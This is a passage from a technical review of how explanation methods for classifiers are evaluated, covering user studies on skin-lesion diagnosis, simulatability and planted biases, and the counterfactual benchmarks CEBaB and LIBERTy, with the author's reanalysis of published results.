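The ABELE and xspells papers use a nearest-neighbour program in place of a human reader. Studies with people measure whether they like or trust an explanation, whether it helps them predict the output of the classifier b, or whether it helps them make better decisions.

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. *SkinSplain* (Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that surgical pen marks change a classifier's output for photographs of skin, because such marks often accompany dangerous lesions in its training data. Suppose an explanation shows a doctor that b called a harmless mole a melanoma because of the ink. She will trust b less, but she can now predict its output for other marked moles, and she may spare the patient an operation. If the explanation had shown her several similar-looking melanomas instead, she might have trusted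 b more and operated.

Measuring simulatability, a person's ability to predict b's output, comes closest to testing whether an explanation is right, because the predictions can be checked against b's actual output. Most papers that propose an explanation method measure none of the three. Katzke and colleagues cite a survey that found user studies in only one in five such papers, close to the 21 per cent that Keane's team counted for counterfactual methods.

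Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, asked online workers to compare explanation methods for images, text, audio and sensor data. The workers preferred examples for everything except text, where they preferred LIME, which marks words. The result for text is a bad sign for xspells, but people can prefer an explanation that teaches them nothing about the classifier.

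### The skin-lesion survey

Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*, tested ABELE's explanations of their skin-lesion classifier on 156 people. Of these, 94 per cent had a scientific background, and about a quarter had studied medicine or dermatology. The survey had ten cases with four parts each:

1. Participants saw an unlabelled photograph with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses.
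2. They saw a photograph with b's label and rated their confidence in the label from 0 to 100.
3. They saw the same photograph and label with ABELE's explanation, and rated their confidence again.
4. They rated how much the exemplars and counter-exemplars had helped, and how far they trusted the explanations.

Participants never learned whether their answers were right. The label from the classifier b was correct in nine cases. For the sixth case, Metta and colleagues deliberately chose a wrong label and showed exemplars and counter-exemplars that matched it.

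In the first part, participants chose the right diagnosis 82.0 per cent of the time. People with medical training reached 91.3 per cent and the others 78.7 per cent. Metta and colleagues conclude that the explanations help with classification, at least for experts. But nobody did this task without explanations, so the experts may have scored higher because they knew more about skin. The others may have needed only to judge which pair of pictures looked more like the photograph. Metta and colleagues describe the task as the human version of ABELE's nearest-neighbour test.

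The confidence ratings do have a comparison, since participants gave them before and after seeing the explanation. Averaging the published figures for the nine correct labels gives:

| Participants | Correct labels, before | Correct labels, after | Wrong label, before | Wrong label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 73.2 | 80.7 | 39.2 | 61.8 |
| Others | 68.9 | 77.1 | 54.4 | 76.3 |

Confidence rose most for the one wrong label. Before seeing the explanation, non-experts were 14.5 points less confident in the wrong label than in the correct labels on average. Afterwards, the difference was less than a point. Experts remained more suspicious of the wrong label, but the difference for them also shrank, from 34 points to 19.

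This result rests on a single wrong label, which is weak evidence, and confidence that starts low has more room to rise. Still, one would expect it, because b by definition gives exemplars the same label as the image being explained. If b mistakes a mole for a melanoma, ABELE will show other pictures that b labels as melanomas, and they will seem to confirm the mistake. Metta and colleagues suggest that participants at first reject wrong advice but accept it when further wrong advice agrees with it.

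The confidence figures for experts may come from very few people. The accuracy figures fit a group in which 27 per cent are experts. But before the explanation, average confidence in the wrong label was 39.2 for experts, 54.4 for non-experts and 53.1 for all participants, which is possible only if experts made up about 9 per cent of those who answered. All 20 published averages for experts are also multiples of 0.2, as they would be if five people had answered in whole numbers. With 40 people, the chance of this would be about one in a million.

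Metta and colleagues also expected the wrong label to damage trust in later cases. Experts' average confidence in the explanations did fall, from 78.0 in the first five cases to 64.0 in the last four, but participants as a whole showed no significant drop. The later cases used different photographs, which may account for much of the fall. In the case right after the wrong label, experts rated b's label 94.0 before seeing any explanation, their second-highest initial rating.

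Both groups found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars. Metta and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible diagnoses. With two labels, a counter-exemplar shows the only alternative, but with eight it shows only one of seven alternatives.

The survey appears in three papers. The 2021 preprint by Metta, Beretta and colleagues, *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, includes participants who completed at least 27 per cent of the questionnaire, while the 2023 paper sets the limit at 10 per cent. Both report the same averages and describe the limit as one complete case out of ten, so the 27 is probably a mistake. Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, again report 156 participants and the same results, so this is not a replication. They add that experts responded to detailed technical explanations and laypeople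 to simple visual ones, but the survey they describe could not have shown this because it gave everyone the same kind of explanation.

### Did the skin classifier deserve more trust?

The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.838 on validation data. Balanced accuracy is the share of lesions that the classifier labels correctly within each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses. The validation data came from the same collection as the training data, and the team also used them to choose the final version of the network. In their first paper on skin lesions, Metta and colleagues report that the classifier scored only 0.488 on the official test of the competition that supplied the photographs.

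They suggest that the official test may have been harder because it includes lesions of unknown type, which do not occur in the training data. This can explain only part of the drop. If the classifier had recognised none of the unknown lesions but done as well as before on the other eight categories, its average over the nine categories would have been 8 × 0.838 / 9 = 0.745. Its actual score was 0.488, so it recognised at most about 55 per cent of the lesions in the new photographs of an average known category, down from 83.8 per cent.

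The papers on the survey describe the classifier by the 0.838 alone. The 2024 paper adds results for each diagnosis, apparently also from the validation data. The classifier found 82 per cent of the melanomas, and 72 per cent of the lesions it called melanomas were melanomas. For squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, only 36 per cent of its positive results were correct. (The shares of lesions found in this table average 0.889, not 0.838, so they may come from a different version of the network.)

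Across the survey, average confidence in the classifier's labels rose from 67.7 to 77.1. This was mostly justified within the survey, because nine of the ten labels Metta and colleagues had chosen were correct. For a doctor who uses the classifier on new patients, even 67.7 may be too high, because the classifier misses almost half of the lesions in an average category. The comparison is rough, since balanced accuracy gives rare diagnoses as much weight as common ones. But users of such a classifier need to know when to doubt it, and the survey shows only that ABELE's explanations raise confidence.

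Katzke and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for how well a person's trust in a system matches its reliability. They built a web application, SkinSplain, to measure it. Users can blur, rotate or brighten a photograph of a skin lesion and see how the classifier's output changes. The application can also show the most similar melanoma and the most similar harmless lesion from the training data, and users report how much they trust the result. Katzke and colleagues describe a preregistered study of whether laypeople's trust becomes better calibrated when they see inputs on which the classifier does badly, but do not report its results.

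### Predicting the classifier's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability on sentences from film reviews and on census records. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice. In a forward test, people predict b's output for new inputs:

1. They study 16 examples with the true labels and b's outputs, but no explanations.
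2. They predict b's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict b's output for the same new inputs again.

In a counterfactual test, participants see an input, the classifier b's output for it, and an altered version of the input. They then predict b's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. In both tests, the effect of the explanations is the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

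Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that b was wrong on half of them, because otherwise people could have predicted b's output by judging the reviews themselves. In the counterfactual test, b's output changed for half of the altered inputs.

Two of the five explanation methods resemble the ones in earlier sections. The decision boundary method looks for a version of the input with a different label and as few changed words as possible, then shows the path to it one word at a time, with the gap between the positive and negative scores at each step. The prototype method shows the most similar of a set of stored examples and the words that make it similar. It works only with a special classifier that scores each label c by

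f(x)_c = max over the prototypes p of label c of exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²),

where g(x) is the network's internal vector for the input x. The prototype on display therefore did determine the score, unlike an exemplar from xspells.

The other methods were LIME, Anchor and a composite of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with its 95 per cent confidence interval. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

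| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

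Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on census records and the prototype method on the counterfactual test. About one of the 20 would do so by chance even if no explanation helped. No method clearly helped with film reviews, where people started from an average accuracy of 62.7 per cent. But the intervals are so wide that the data are compatible with a ten-point improvement from the decision boundary method.

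Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but no group went through both rounds without explanations, so part of a gain could come from practice. This matters less when comparing methods, since everyone had the same practice.

One of their examples shows why a counterfactual can be of little use to a reader, who learns one set of changes that flips the label but has to guess whether another set will. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The decision boundary method offered a negative version that replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique". People then had to predict the output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The correct answer was negative, but only 7 of 13 responses across all methods were right. The scores along the path showed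 how far each of the three replacements moved the classifier, but not what "teary" or "devoid" would do.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for b's output. For film reviews, LIME received the highest average rating, 4.8, and the decision boundary method the lowest, 3.9. These ratings didn't reliably predict whether people later answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Any connection is weak, so Jeyakumar's finding about preferences is little evidence of simulatability.

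Such tests are slow and expensive, and some researchers now have language models make the predictions instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states in its subtitle that these simulators "can bypass explanations". For example, a model that can judge a film review by itself could often predict b's output without reading the explanation, because b is usually right. Making b wrong on half of the test items, as Hase and Bansal did, would remove that shortcut.

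### Finding a planted bias

Asking people to predict b's outputs tests only indirectly whether they know which features b uses. When researchers have planted those features themselves, they can ask people directly. *Two4Two* (2021) introduces artificial pictures of abstract figures for this purpose. The classifier was supposed to tell two kinds of figure apart by the position of their arms, but the training pictures were also biased in colour and rotation, so it learned to use those too.

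Thirty people looked at example pictures and then judged which features the classifier used:

| Feature | Does the classifier use it? | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Arm position | Yes | 83% |
| Colour | Yes (planted) | 43% |
| Rotation | Yes (planted) | 47% |
| Posture | No | 90% |
| Background | No | 83% |

Most people confirmed the intended feature, but fewer than half noticed each bias. At most 17 per cent wrongly accepted an irrelevant feature, so they weren't just guessing. The low detection rates were intended, because the paper presents the examples as a baseline for other methods to beat, and a bias that everyone notices would leave no room for improvement.

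*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used these pictures to test two more elaborate methods against a baseline that relies only on the classifier's outputs. The first produced counterfactual images with an invertible neural network, which can turn its internal values back into a picture. These images did not perform significantly better than the baseline. The second explained the classifier using automatically discovered concepts, but participants could not identify the relevant attributes from them.

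This result is the most direct evidence against assuming that generated counterfactuals are worth the effort, because the right answer was known. It covers only one kind of counterfactual and a simple set of images, but the paper argues that a method that fails on these would probably also fail on natural images whose features overlap.

### Judging whether a label is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021; not the Nguyen who led CEval) tested real images as explanations. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph with b's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Before each question, everyone saw a short definition of the label and three random training images of that class that b had labelled correctly. One group received no further explanation. Another also saw exemplars, which were the three training images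 with the same label nearest to the photograph in the network's feature space. The study did not use counter-exemplars.

Three more groups saw heatmaps. GradCAM calculates them from gradients, and extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that most strongly support the label. The third kind of heatmap came from a separate network that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture and does not use b.

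The photographs came from ImageNet and from Stanford Dogs, a subset with 120 breeds. The table shows the average accuracy of participants' decisions:

| Shown in the question besides the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
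| Score and three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Showing people the nearest images gave the best result on ImageNet but made their decisions worse on dogs. In one ImageNet example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeets all had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so the error was obvious. For dogs, the nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and laypeople couldn't tell the two apart.

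The choice of photographs also affects these figures. A third were ordinary photographs that b labelled correctly, a third were ordinary photographs that it labelled wrongly, and a third were adversarial examples, also labelled wrongly. A participant who rejected every label would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, more often than any group in the dog experiment. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each case occurs in practice, the nearest images gave the best result for dogs too, at 82.9 per cent. Accepting b's label whenever its confidence was at least 0.5 gave 81.1 per cent.

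People can make better decisions without understanding b. The conspicuous-object map contains no information about b, yet it was about as useful as GradCAM. Someone who rejects "lorikeet" because of the bird's plumage has learned what lorikeets look like without learning why b made the mistake.

In a smaller experiment, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with examples. The six who used the nearest images were right in 76.7 per cent of 180 decisions, and the five who used GradCAM were right in 68.0 per cent of 150. The difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance even if all the decisions were independent.

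Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores predict how useful a heatmap is. The scores measure whether a heatmap's brightest point or area falls on the object people had outlined. The scores' correlations with the accuracy of people's decisions ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so a method could score highest without helping people decide more accurately.

### Why the results differ

Examples raised confidence in the skin-lesion survey and improved decisions on ImageNet. They had no clear effect on predictions about film reviews, and on the artificial figures, counterfactuals were no better than a simple baseline. The four studies differ in what people had to do, what the explanation had to beat, and how often b was wrong:

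| Study | Task | Comparison | Share of cases with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metta and colleagues | Rate confidence in b's label | The same label alone | 1 in 10 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Decide whether b's label is right | The label, confidence score and three random images of the class | 2 in 3 |
| Hase and Bansal | Predict b's output | Examples without explanations | 1 in 2 |
| *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* | Name the features b uses | A display of b's outputs | – |

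What the explanation was compared with probably explains part of this. In the skin-lesion survey, the alternative contained no examples, so any information from a few extra pictures counted in favour of the explanation. In the studies of film reviews and artificial figures, people could already see how b behaves on other inputs, so the explanation had to add to that. Nguyen's participants had also seen three random images of the class, but the nearest images still gave the best result on ImageNet. Either their closeness to the photograph helped, or having more pictures did.

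The share of wrong labels can even reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations mostly accepted b's labels more often. Suppose an explanation contains no information about b and only raises the share of labels people accept from 60 to 70 per cent, whether the labels are right or wrong. The share of correct decisions then rises from 58 to 66 per cent if b is right in nine cases out of ten, but falls from 47 to 43 per cent if b is wrong in two cases out of three.

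People's knowledge of the subject also matters. Most adults can compare a bird with three lorikeets, but few can compare two breeds of mountain dog, and fewer still can judge a skin lesion. Whether the examples are real or generated may matter too. The nearest images in Nguyen's study were real photographs, whereas ABELE's are synthetic, and none of the four studies compares the two kinds for the same classifier. None uses sentences like those of xspells, whose readers would also have to cope with broken grammar.

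## Reviews edited so that the effect on the classifier can be measured

Nobody knows in advance which features of an ordinary restaurant review a trained classifier b relies on, but anyone can measure how b's output changes when one aspect of the review is edited. For example, a person changes only what the review says about the service, then runs b on both versions. An explanation meant to show how much the service mattered should predict the change in output, and its error is the difference between the predicted and measured change.

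This avoids the problem with CEval, where Nguyen and colleagues treated human edits as models of good explanations. Here the edits are only inputs to b. If praising the waiter leaves b's output unchanged, the right answer is "no effect", whatever the person who wrote the edit expected.

### CEBaB

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark, *CEBaB*, on this idea. They paid crowd workers to edit 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from OpenTable, a booking website. For each edit, they named one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and asked the worker to make the review's opinion of it positive, make it negative, or remove it, while keeping everything else the same. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers then marked each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99 per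 cent of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

A toy review from the paper reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Changing the service to positive gives "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." Let x be the first text, x′ the second, and b(x) the list of probabilities that b assigns to the possible labels. The individual causal concept effect is

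effect(x, x′) = b(x′) − b(x).

An explanation method E receives x and the wanted value c′ of the aspect, here "positive service", but not x′. It returns an estimate E(x, c′) of the effect. Its error is the average distance between estimate and measurement over a set D of such pairs:

error(E) = (1/|D|) · Σ dist(b(x′) − b(x), E(x, c′)).

Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The L2 distance is the ordinary distance between two vectors. The cosine distance compares only their directions, and the norm difference compares only their lengths.

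Suppose that b has three labels and that an explainer uses a real review in place of the missing x′. The review and all the probabilities are invented:

| Text | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, with the rude waiter | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| x′, with the friendly waiter | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| "Great pizza, cosy room and attentive staff" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The measured effect is (−0.15, −0.20, +0.35), and the explainer's estimate is (−0.15, −0.05, +0.20). The L2 distance between them is 0.21, the cosine distance is 0.07 and the norm difference is 0.18. The estimate points in nearly the right direction but is too small. An explainer that always estimated no change would have an L2 error of 0.43 on this review.

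The benchmark also separates the two kinds of ground truth. Changing a review's description of the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the rating predicted by a BERT classifier by 1.42 stars. An explanation of the classifier has to match the 1.42-star effect, even though the 0.98-star effect better describes how diners judge restaurants.

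The measured effects depend on how one worker chose to make the edit, which is a weakness. In 176 pairs of edited texts, both texts had the same original and the same goal. Most of these pairs differed by at most one star in their final rating, which Abraham and colleagues consider minor. But changing noise from negative to positive has an average effect of only 0.72 stars, so a one-star difference is large for some aspects.

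One pair, printed as a random sample, shows how far an edit can go wrong. One edit was meant to make the ambiance negative and produced "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The other was meant to remove any opinion of the ambiance and produced "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The ratings are one star and five stars, and the benchmark counts the whole difference as the effect of no longer mentioning the ambiance. The measurement correctly shows how b responds to the two sentences, but the benchmark's label for what changed between them is wrong.

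### A simple baseline against six explanation methods

Abraham and colleagues used the procedure from the invented example as a baseline called Approx. It uses a separate classifier to predict the four aspect values of x, changes the value in question, and picks at random a real review with the resulting combination of values. The estimate is the difference between b's outputs for that review and for x.

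They compared it with several published methods. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts b's output from the aspect values alone, and compares its predictions before and after the change. CONEXP subtracts b's average output for all reviews with the old value from its average for all reviews with the new one, so it gives the same answer for every review. INLP deletes from b's internal representation the directions that reveal the aspect, and CausaLM retrains the underlying language model to forget it. TCAV measures how b's output responds to a small step in the direction that represents the aspect. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for b's performance among the aspects. The table shows the errors for a BERT classifier with five labels, one for each star rating, so lower is better:

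| Method | Access to b | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Outputs | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Outputs | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Outputs | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Weights | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Training procedure | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Weights | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Weights | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Two random probability vectors | None | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

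Abraham and colleagues conclude that Approx performs best. It does on the norm difference, and it nearly ties with INLP on cosine distance, but S-Learner has a lower L2 error for all four classifiers they tested with five labels. Access to b's weights brought little advantage, which is encouraging for model-agnostic methods.

The comparison is not quite fair to the methods that use weights. Approx and S-Learner receive the value the aspect should change to and the predicted values of the other aspects. TCAV and ConceptSHAP receive neither, and INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect from the text.

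Approx also looks weaker when compared with an explainer that always predicts no change. Such an explainer would have an L2 error and a norm difference both equal to the average size of the true effects, and its estimate would have no direction. CausaLM's results for one of the other classifiers, an LSTM, match this pattern, with 0.76 on both measures and a cosine distance of 1.00. Approx had an L2 error of 0.86 on the same classifier, so by that measure a carefully matched review predicted the effect of an edit less accurately than assuming no effect. With only two labels the order reversed, and Approx scored 0.20 against 0.28.

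This is probably because a single real review also differs in many other ways. Two reviews can both praise the food, the room and the staff, but one may be ecstatic and the other polite, and that difference also affects b's output.

### Real reviews as stand-ins for edits

A matched real review resembles a counter-exemplar selected from a collection. The match must have the wanted aspects, but b need not give it a different label from x. If b does, the review is a counter-exemplar for x, and otherwise it is an exemplar.

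Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, compared several ways to choose the match, and also had language models write the edited review. They explained five classifiers, including two versions of Llama 2, on CEBaB. For each review they used either one stand-in or the average over ten. The table gives the error averaged over the classifiers and the three distances:

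| How the method gets a stand-in for x′ | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on CEBaB's human edits, rewrites x | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT rewrites x after seeing three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT rewrites x without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match by an encoder trained for this purpose | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match by predicted aspects (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match by general similarity of meaning | 0.59 | 0.51 |
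| Match by an encoder trained to predict the stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the wanted value of the aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting x works much better than finding a real review, as one would expect, because a rewrite keeps the lobster, the decor and the writer's tone. More surprisingly, ten random reviews that share only the new value of one aspect (0.54) predict the effect better than one review matched on all four (0.58). Averaging cancels many of the accidental differences that remain in a single text, even a carefully selected one. This is a reason for caution when drawing conclusions from one counter-exemplar.

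The encoder trained for matching is the paper's own method. It picks the candidates whose vectors are closest to that of x. During training, the method pulls x towards two sorts of text:

- versions of x in which ChatGPT has changed the right aspect;
- real reviews with the right combination of aspects.

It pushes x away from versions in which ChatGPT has changed the wrong aspect and from real reviews with the wrong combination. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits themselves to the candidates, the method usually found them, and its error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The original error therefore comes mostly from the lack of good candidates in a small collection of reviews, rather than from poor choices among them. Matching is up to a thousand times faster than asking a language model for a rewrite. The value of the aspect must be known for each candidate, but labels from ChatGPT worked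 about as well as labels from people.

Gat and colleagues also define a weaker requirement than accurate estimation, which they call order-faithfulness. A method is order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger average effect on b. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while a hidden common cause can make a method that uses only the observed data rank changes wrongly. The proof assumes that b's average output is the same for the approximate counterfactuals as for real interventions. A rewrite that also makes the review more enthusiastic breaks that assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular language model or set of matches will give an order-faithful method.

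They repeated the experiment on tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, with a classifier that detects whether the writer is for or against. To produce the reference texts, GPT-4 rewrote each tweet so that it seemed to come from someone of another age, gender or job. Matches had to come from tweets on a different subject. Rewriting by ChatGPT again beat matching, with an average error of 0.39, against 0.59 for the best matching method and 0.66 for random matches. Because ChatGPT and GPT-4 are related, this result reflects how similarly they write more than how well either explains the classifier.

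Stand-ins can also be used as training data. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to imitate b. It receives x with a marker for the wanted change, and learns to output what b outputs for the changed review. One version was trained on 19,684 pairs from human edits, and the other on 74,574 pairs from matched real reviews. Wu and colleagues report that both achieved the best results on CEBaB at the time. The method requires training a new network for each classifier to be explained.

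### LIBERTy

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (January 2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that CEBaB's reviews are short and simple and that its four aspects do not influence one another. Their main objection is that a person invents each edit, so methods may score well by imitating human editors. The results of Gat and colleagues give this some support, since the best method in their table had learned from edits in the same collection as the test edits.

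LIBERTy replaces the editors with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determines every fact in a text. One of its three datasets consists of interviews with nurses, and the task is to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work. Age A has the values 0 (24–32 years), 1 (34–44) and 2 (46–55). Tenure T, the number of years in the job, depends on it:

T = round(0.8 · A + ε), limited to the values 0, 1 and 2,

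where ε is random noise. Further equations determine the nurse's licence, department and seniority. GPT-4o then writes the interview from these values, a template for the conversation and a few invented facts about the person. It always picks the most probable next word, so the same inputs give the same text.

To create a counterfactual, the program changes one value, keeps the noise, the template and the personal facts, and recalculates everything that depends on the change. For example, a nurse with A = 0 and ε = 0.1 has a tenure of round(0.1) = 0, which stands for 4 to 9 years. Setting A to 2 changes her tenure to round(1.7) = 2, which stands for 20 to 25 years. GPT-4o writes a new interview with the new age and tenure, and the difference between b's outputs for the two interviews is the effect of age.

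The other datasets are forum posts by patients, where the task is to name the disease, and personal statements by job applicants, where the task is to rate the candidate. Each dataset has between 932 and 1,317 test pairs, and the texts average more than 300 words. Thirteen annotators checked a sample and could find or infer 94.2 per cent of the intended facts in the texts, but only 84.7 per cent in the personal statements. If GPT-4o leaves out a fact, b cannot respond to it, and the measured effect is too small.

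Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of five models. DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 had been trained for the tasks on LIBERTy's texts, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o had not. The error distance is the average of CEBaB's three distances. Order-faithfulness tests, for each label, whether an explanation correctly ranks two possible changes to the same text by how much they raise the label's measured probability. If better education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.35 and a different age raises it by 0.10, an explanation that scores them 3 and 1 ranks them correctly. Because only the order matters, the measure suits methods whose scores have no fixed scale. Random guesses would be right about half the time.

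| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match by an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Match by probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Match by predicted concepts (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Match by general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Match by an encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
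| Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites x | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (deletes the concept inside b) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

All the matching methods average over three texts. Toker and colleagues could run LEACE only on the disease posts and only on models whose internals they could change.

The ranking is almost the reverse of the one on CEBaB. Rewriting by a language model was clearly the best method there, but here it orders the effects no better than chance. The best method in this table is an encoder trained to predict the label, whereas a similar encoder did no better than random matches on CEBaB when each method used one text. Toker and colleagues nonetheless write that their findings about matching agree with those of Gat and colleagues.

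The winning encoder is a DeBERTa model trained on the same task as one of the models it explains. When the explained model is DeBERTa, matching by this encoder is close to looking inside b, and the error is 0.16. For GPT-4o the error is 0.48, only slightly lower than with the other matching methods. The average therefore overstates how well the method would do on an unfamiliar black box.

Gemini might have scored slightly better with a different prompt. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts and kept the one that tells Gemini which facts may change as a consequence, calling it the best. But in their results, the prompt that holds all other facts fixed did better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 instead of 0.54. The difference is too small to change the ranking.

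They conclude that language models fail because they edit as people do instead of following the mechanism that produced the text. But Gemini was not given the equations that make up that mechanism, so it had no basis for giving an older nurse 20 years of service, as the equations for this invented population do. The matching methods, by contrast, chose from texts that the same equations had produced.

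LIBERTy and CEBaB also measure different effects on b. Suppose that b ignores a nurse's age and uses only her tenure. LIBERTy would record a large effect of age, because tenure changes with it. An edit that changed only the age would show no effect. The first result shows how b's output would differ if the nurse were older and everything that depends on her age changed too. A developer who wants to know which parts of the text b relies on needs the second. In one pair of interviews from LIBERTy, changing the nurse's gender from male to female also moves the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, and the interviewer no longer greets the nurse as James.

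The same pairs show how strongly a model responds to each fact, without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o responds little to race, gender and age, and suspect that its developers trained it to do so. This fits the personal statements, where changing the gender moved its output by 0.21, while the equations imply an effect of 0.37 on the true rating. But in the nurse interviews, changing the race moved its output by 0.72, the most of all five models and more than the 0.48 that the equations imply. Since GPT-4o never learned from these texts, a weak response could also mean that its ratings rest on different assumptions from those in the equations.

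### Claims about language models, labelled by experiment

Both benchmarks require a list of concepts drawn up beforehand. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) instead uses an AI agent to look for the causes. Its system, CHIVE, sends tens of thousands of prompts to a language model and collects 30 responses to each. A second model searches the responses for odd behaviour, proposes possible causes, and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment it edits the prompt, collects new responses, and records how often the behaviour still occurs.

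In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained a short program containing a function that returns random numbers. When called with 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

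Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". They label a claim true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by 15 or less, and discard results in between. They also use language models to filter out edits that change several things at once and cases where the behaviour shifts for no apparent reason. With 30 responses to each version, chance alone will almost never produce a change of 50 points. The "false" labels are less certain, because an edit that really shifts the frequency from 35 to 65 per cent would appear to shift it by 15 points or less about one time in nine.

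The researchers used the claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activations and describe them in words or as lists of features. An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of two other predictors. A language model also checked whether one tool's descriptions ever stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour. They did so for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims, although the tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour. A set of exemplars may likewise contain the decisive word without showing the reader that it is decisive.

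Karvonen and colleagues also trained language models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved greatly, to the level of Claude Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the effects just as well, so the skill did not depend on a model having special access to its own workings.

They concede that nobody needs such predictions when the edit can be run. The test is a proxy for cases where no clean edit exists, and a tool could do better or worse in those cases. The activation tools are not model-agnostic, but the test could instead use any explanation that a predictor can read.

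### From example sentences to an estimated effect

xspells returns sentences, while CEBaB scores numbers. Abraham and colleagues, Gat and colleagues and Toker and colleagues did not include it among the methods they compared, and the matching methods are the closest relatives in their experiments. But the sentences that xspells generates can play the same part as matched reviews:

1. Choose a review x from CEBaB and a change, such as service from negative to positive.
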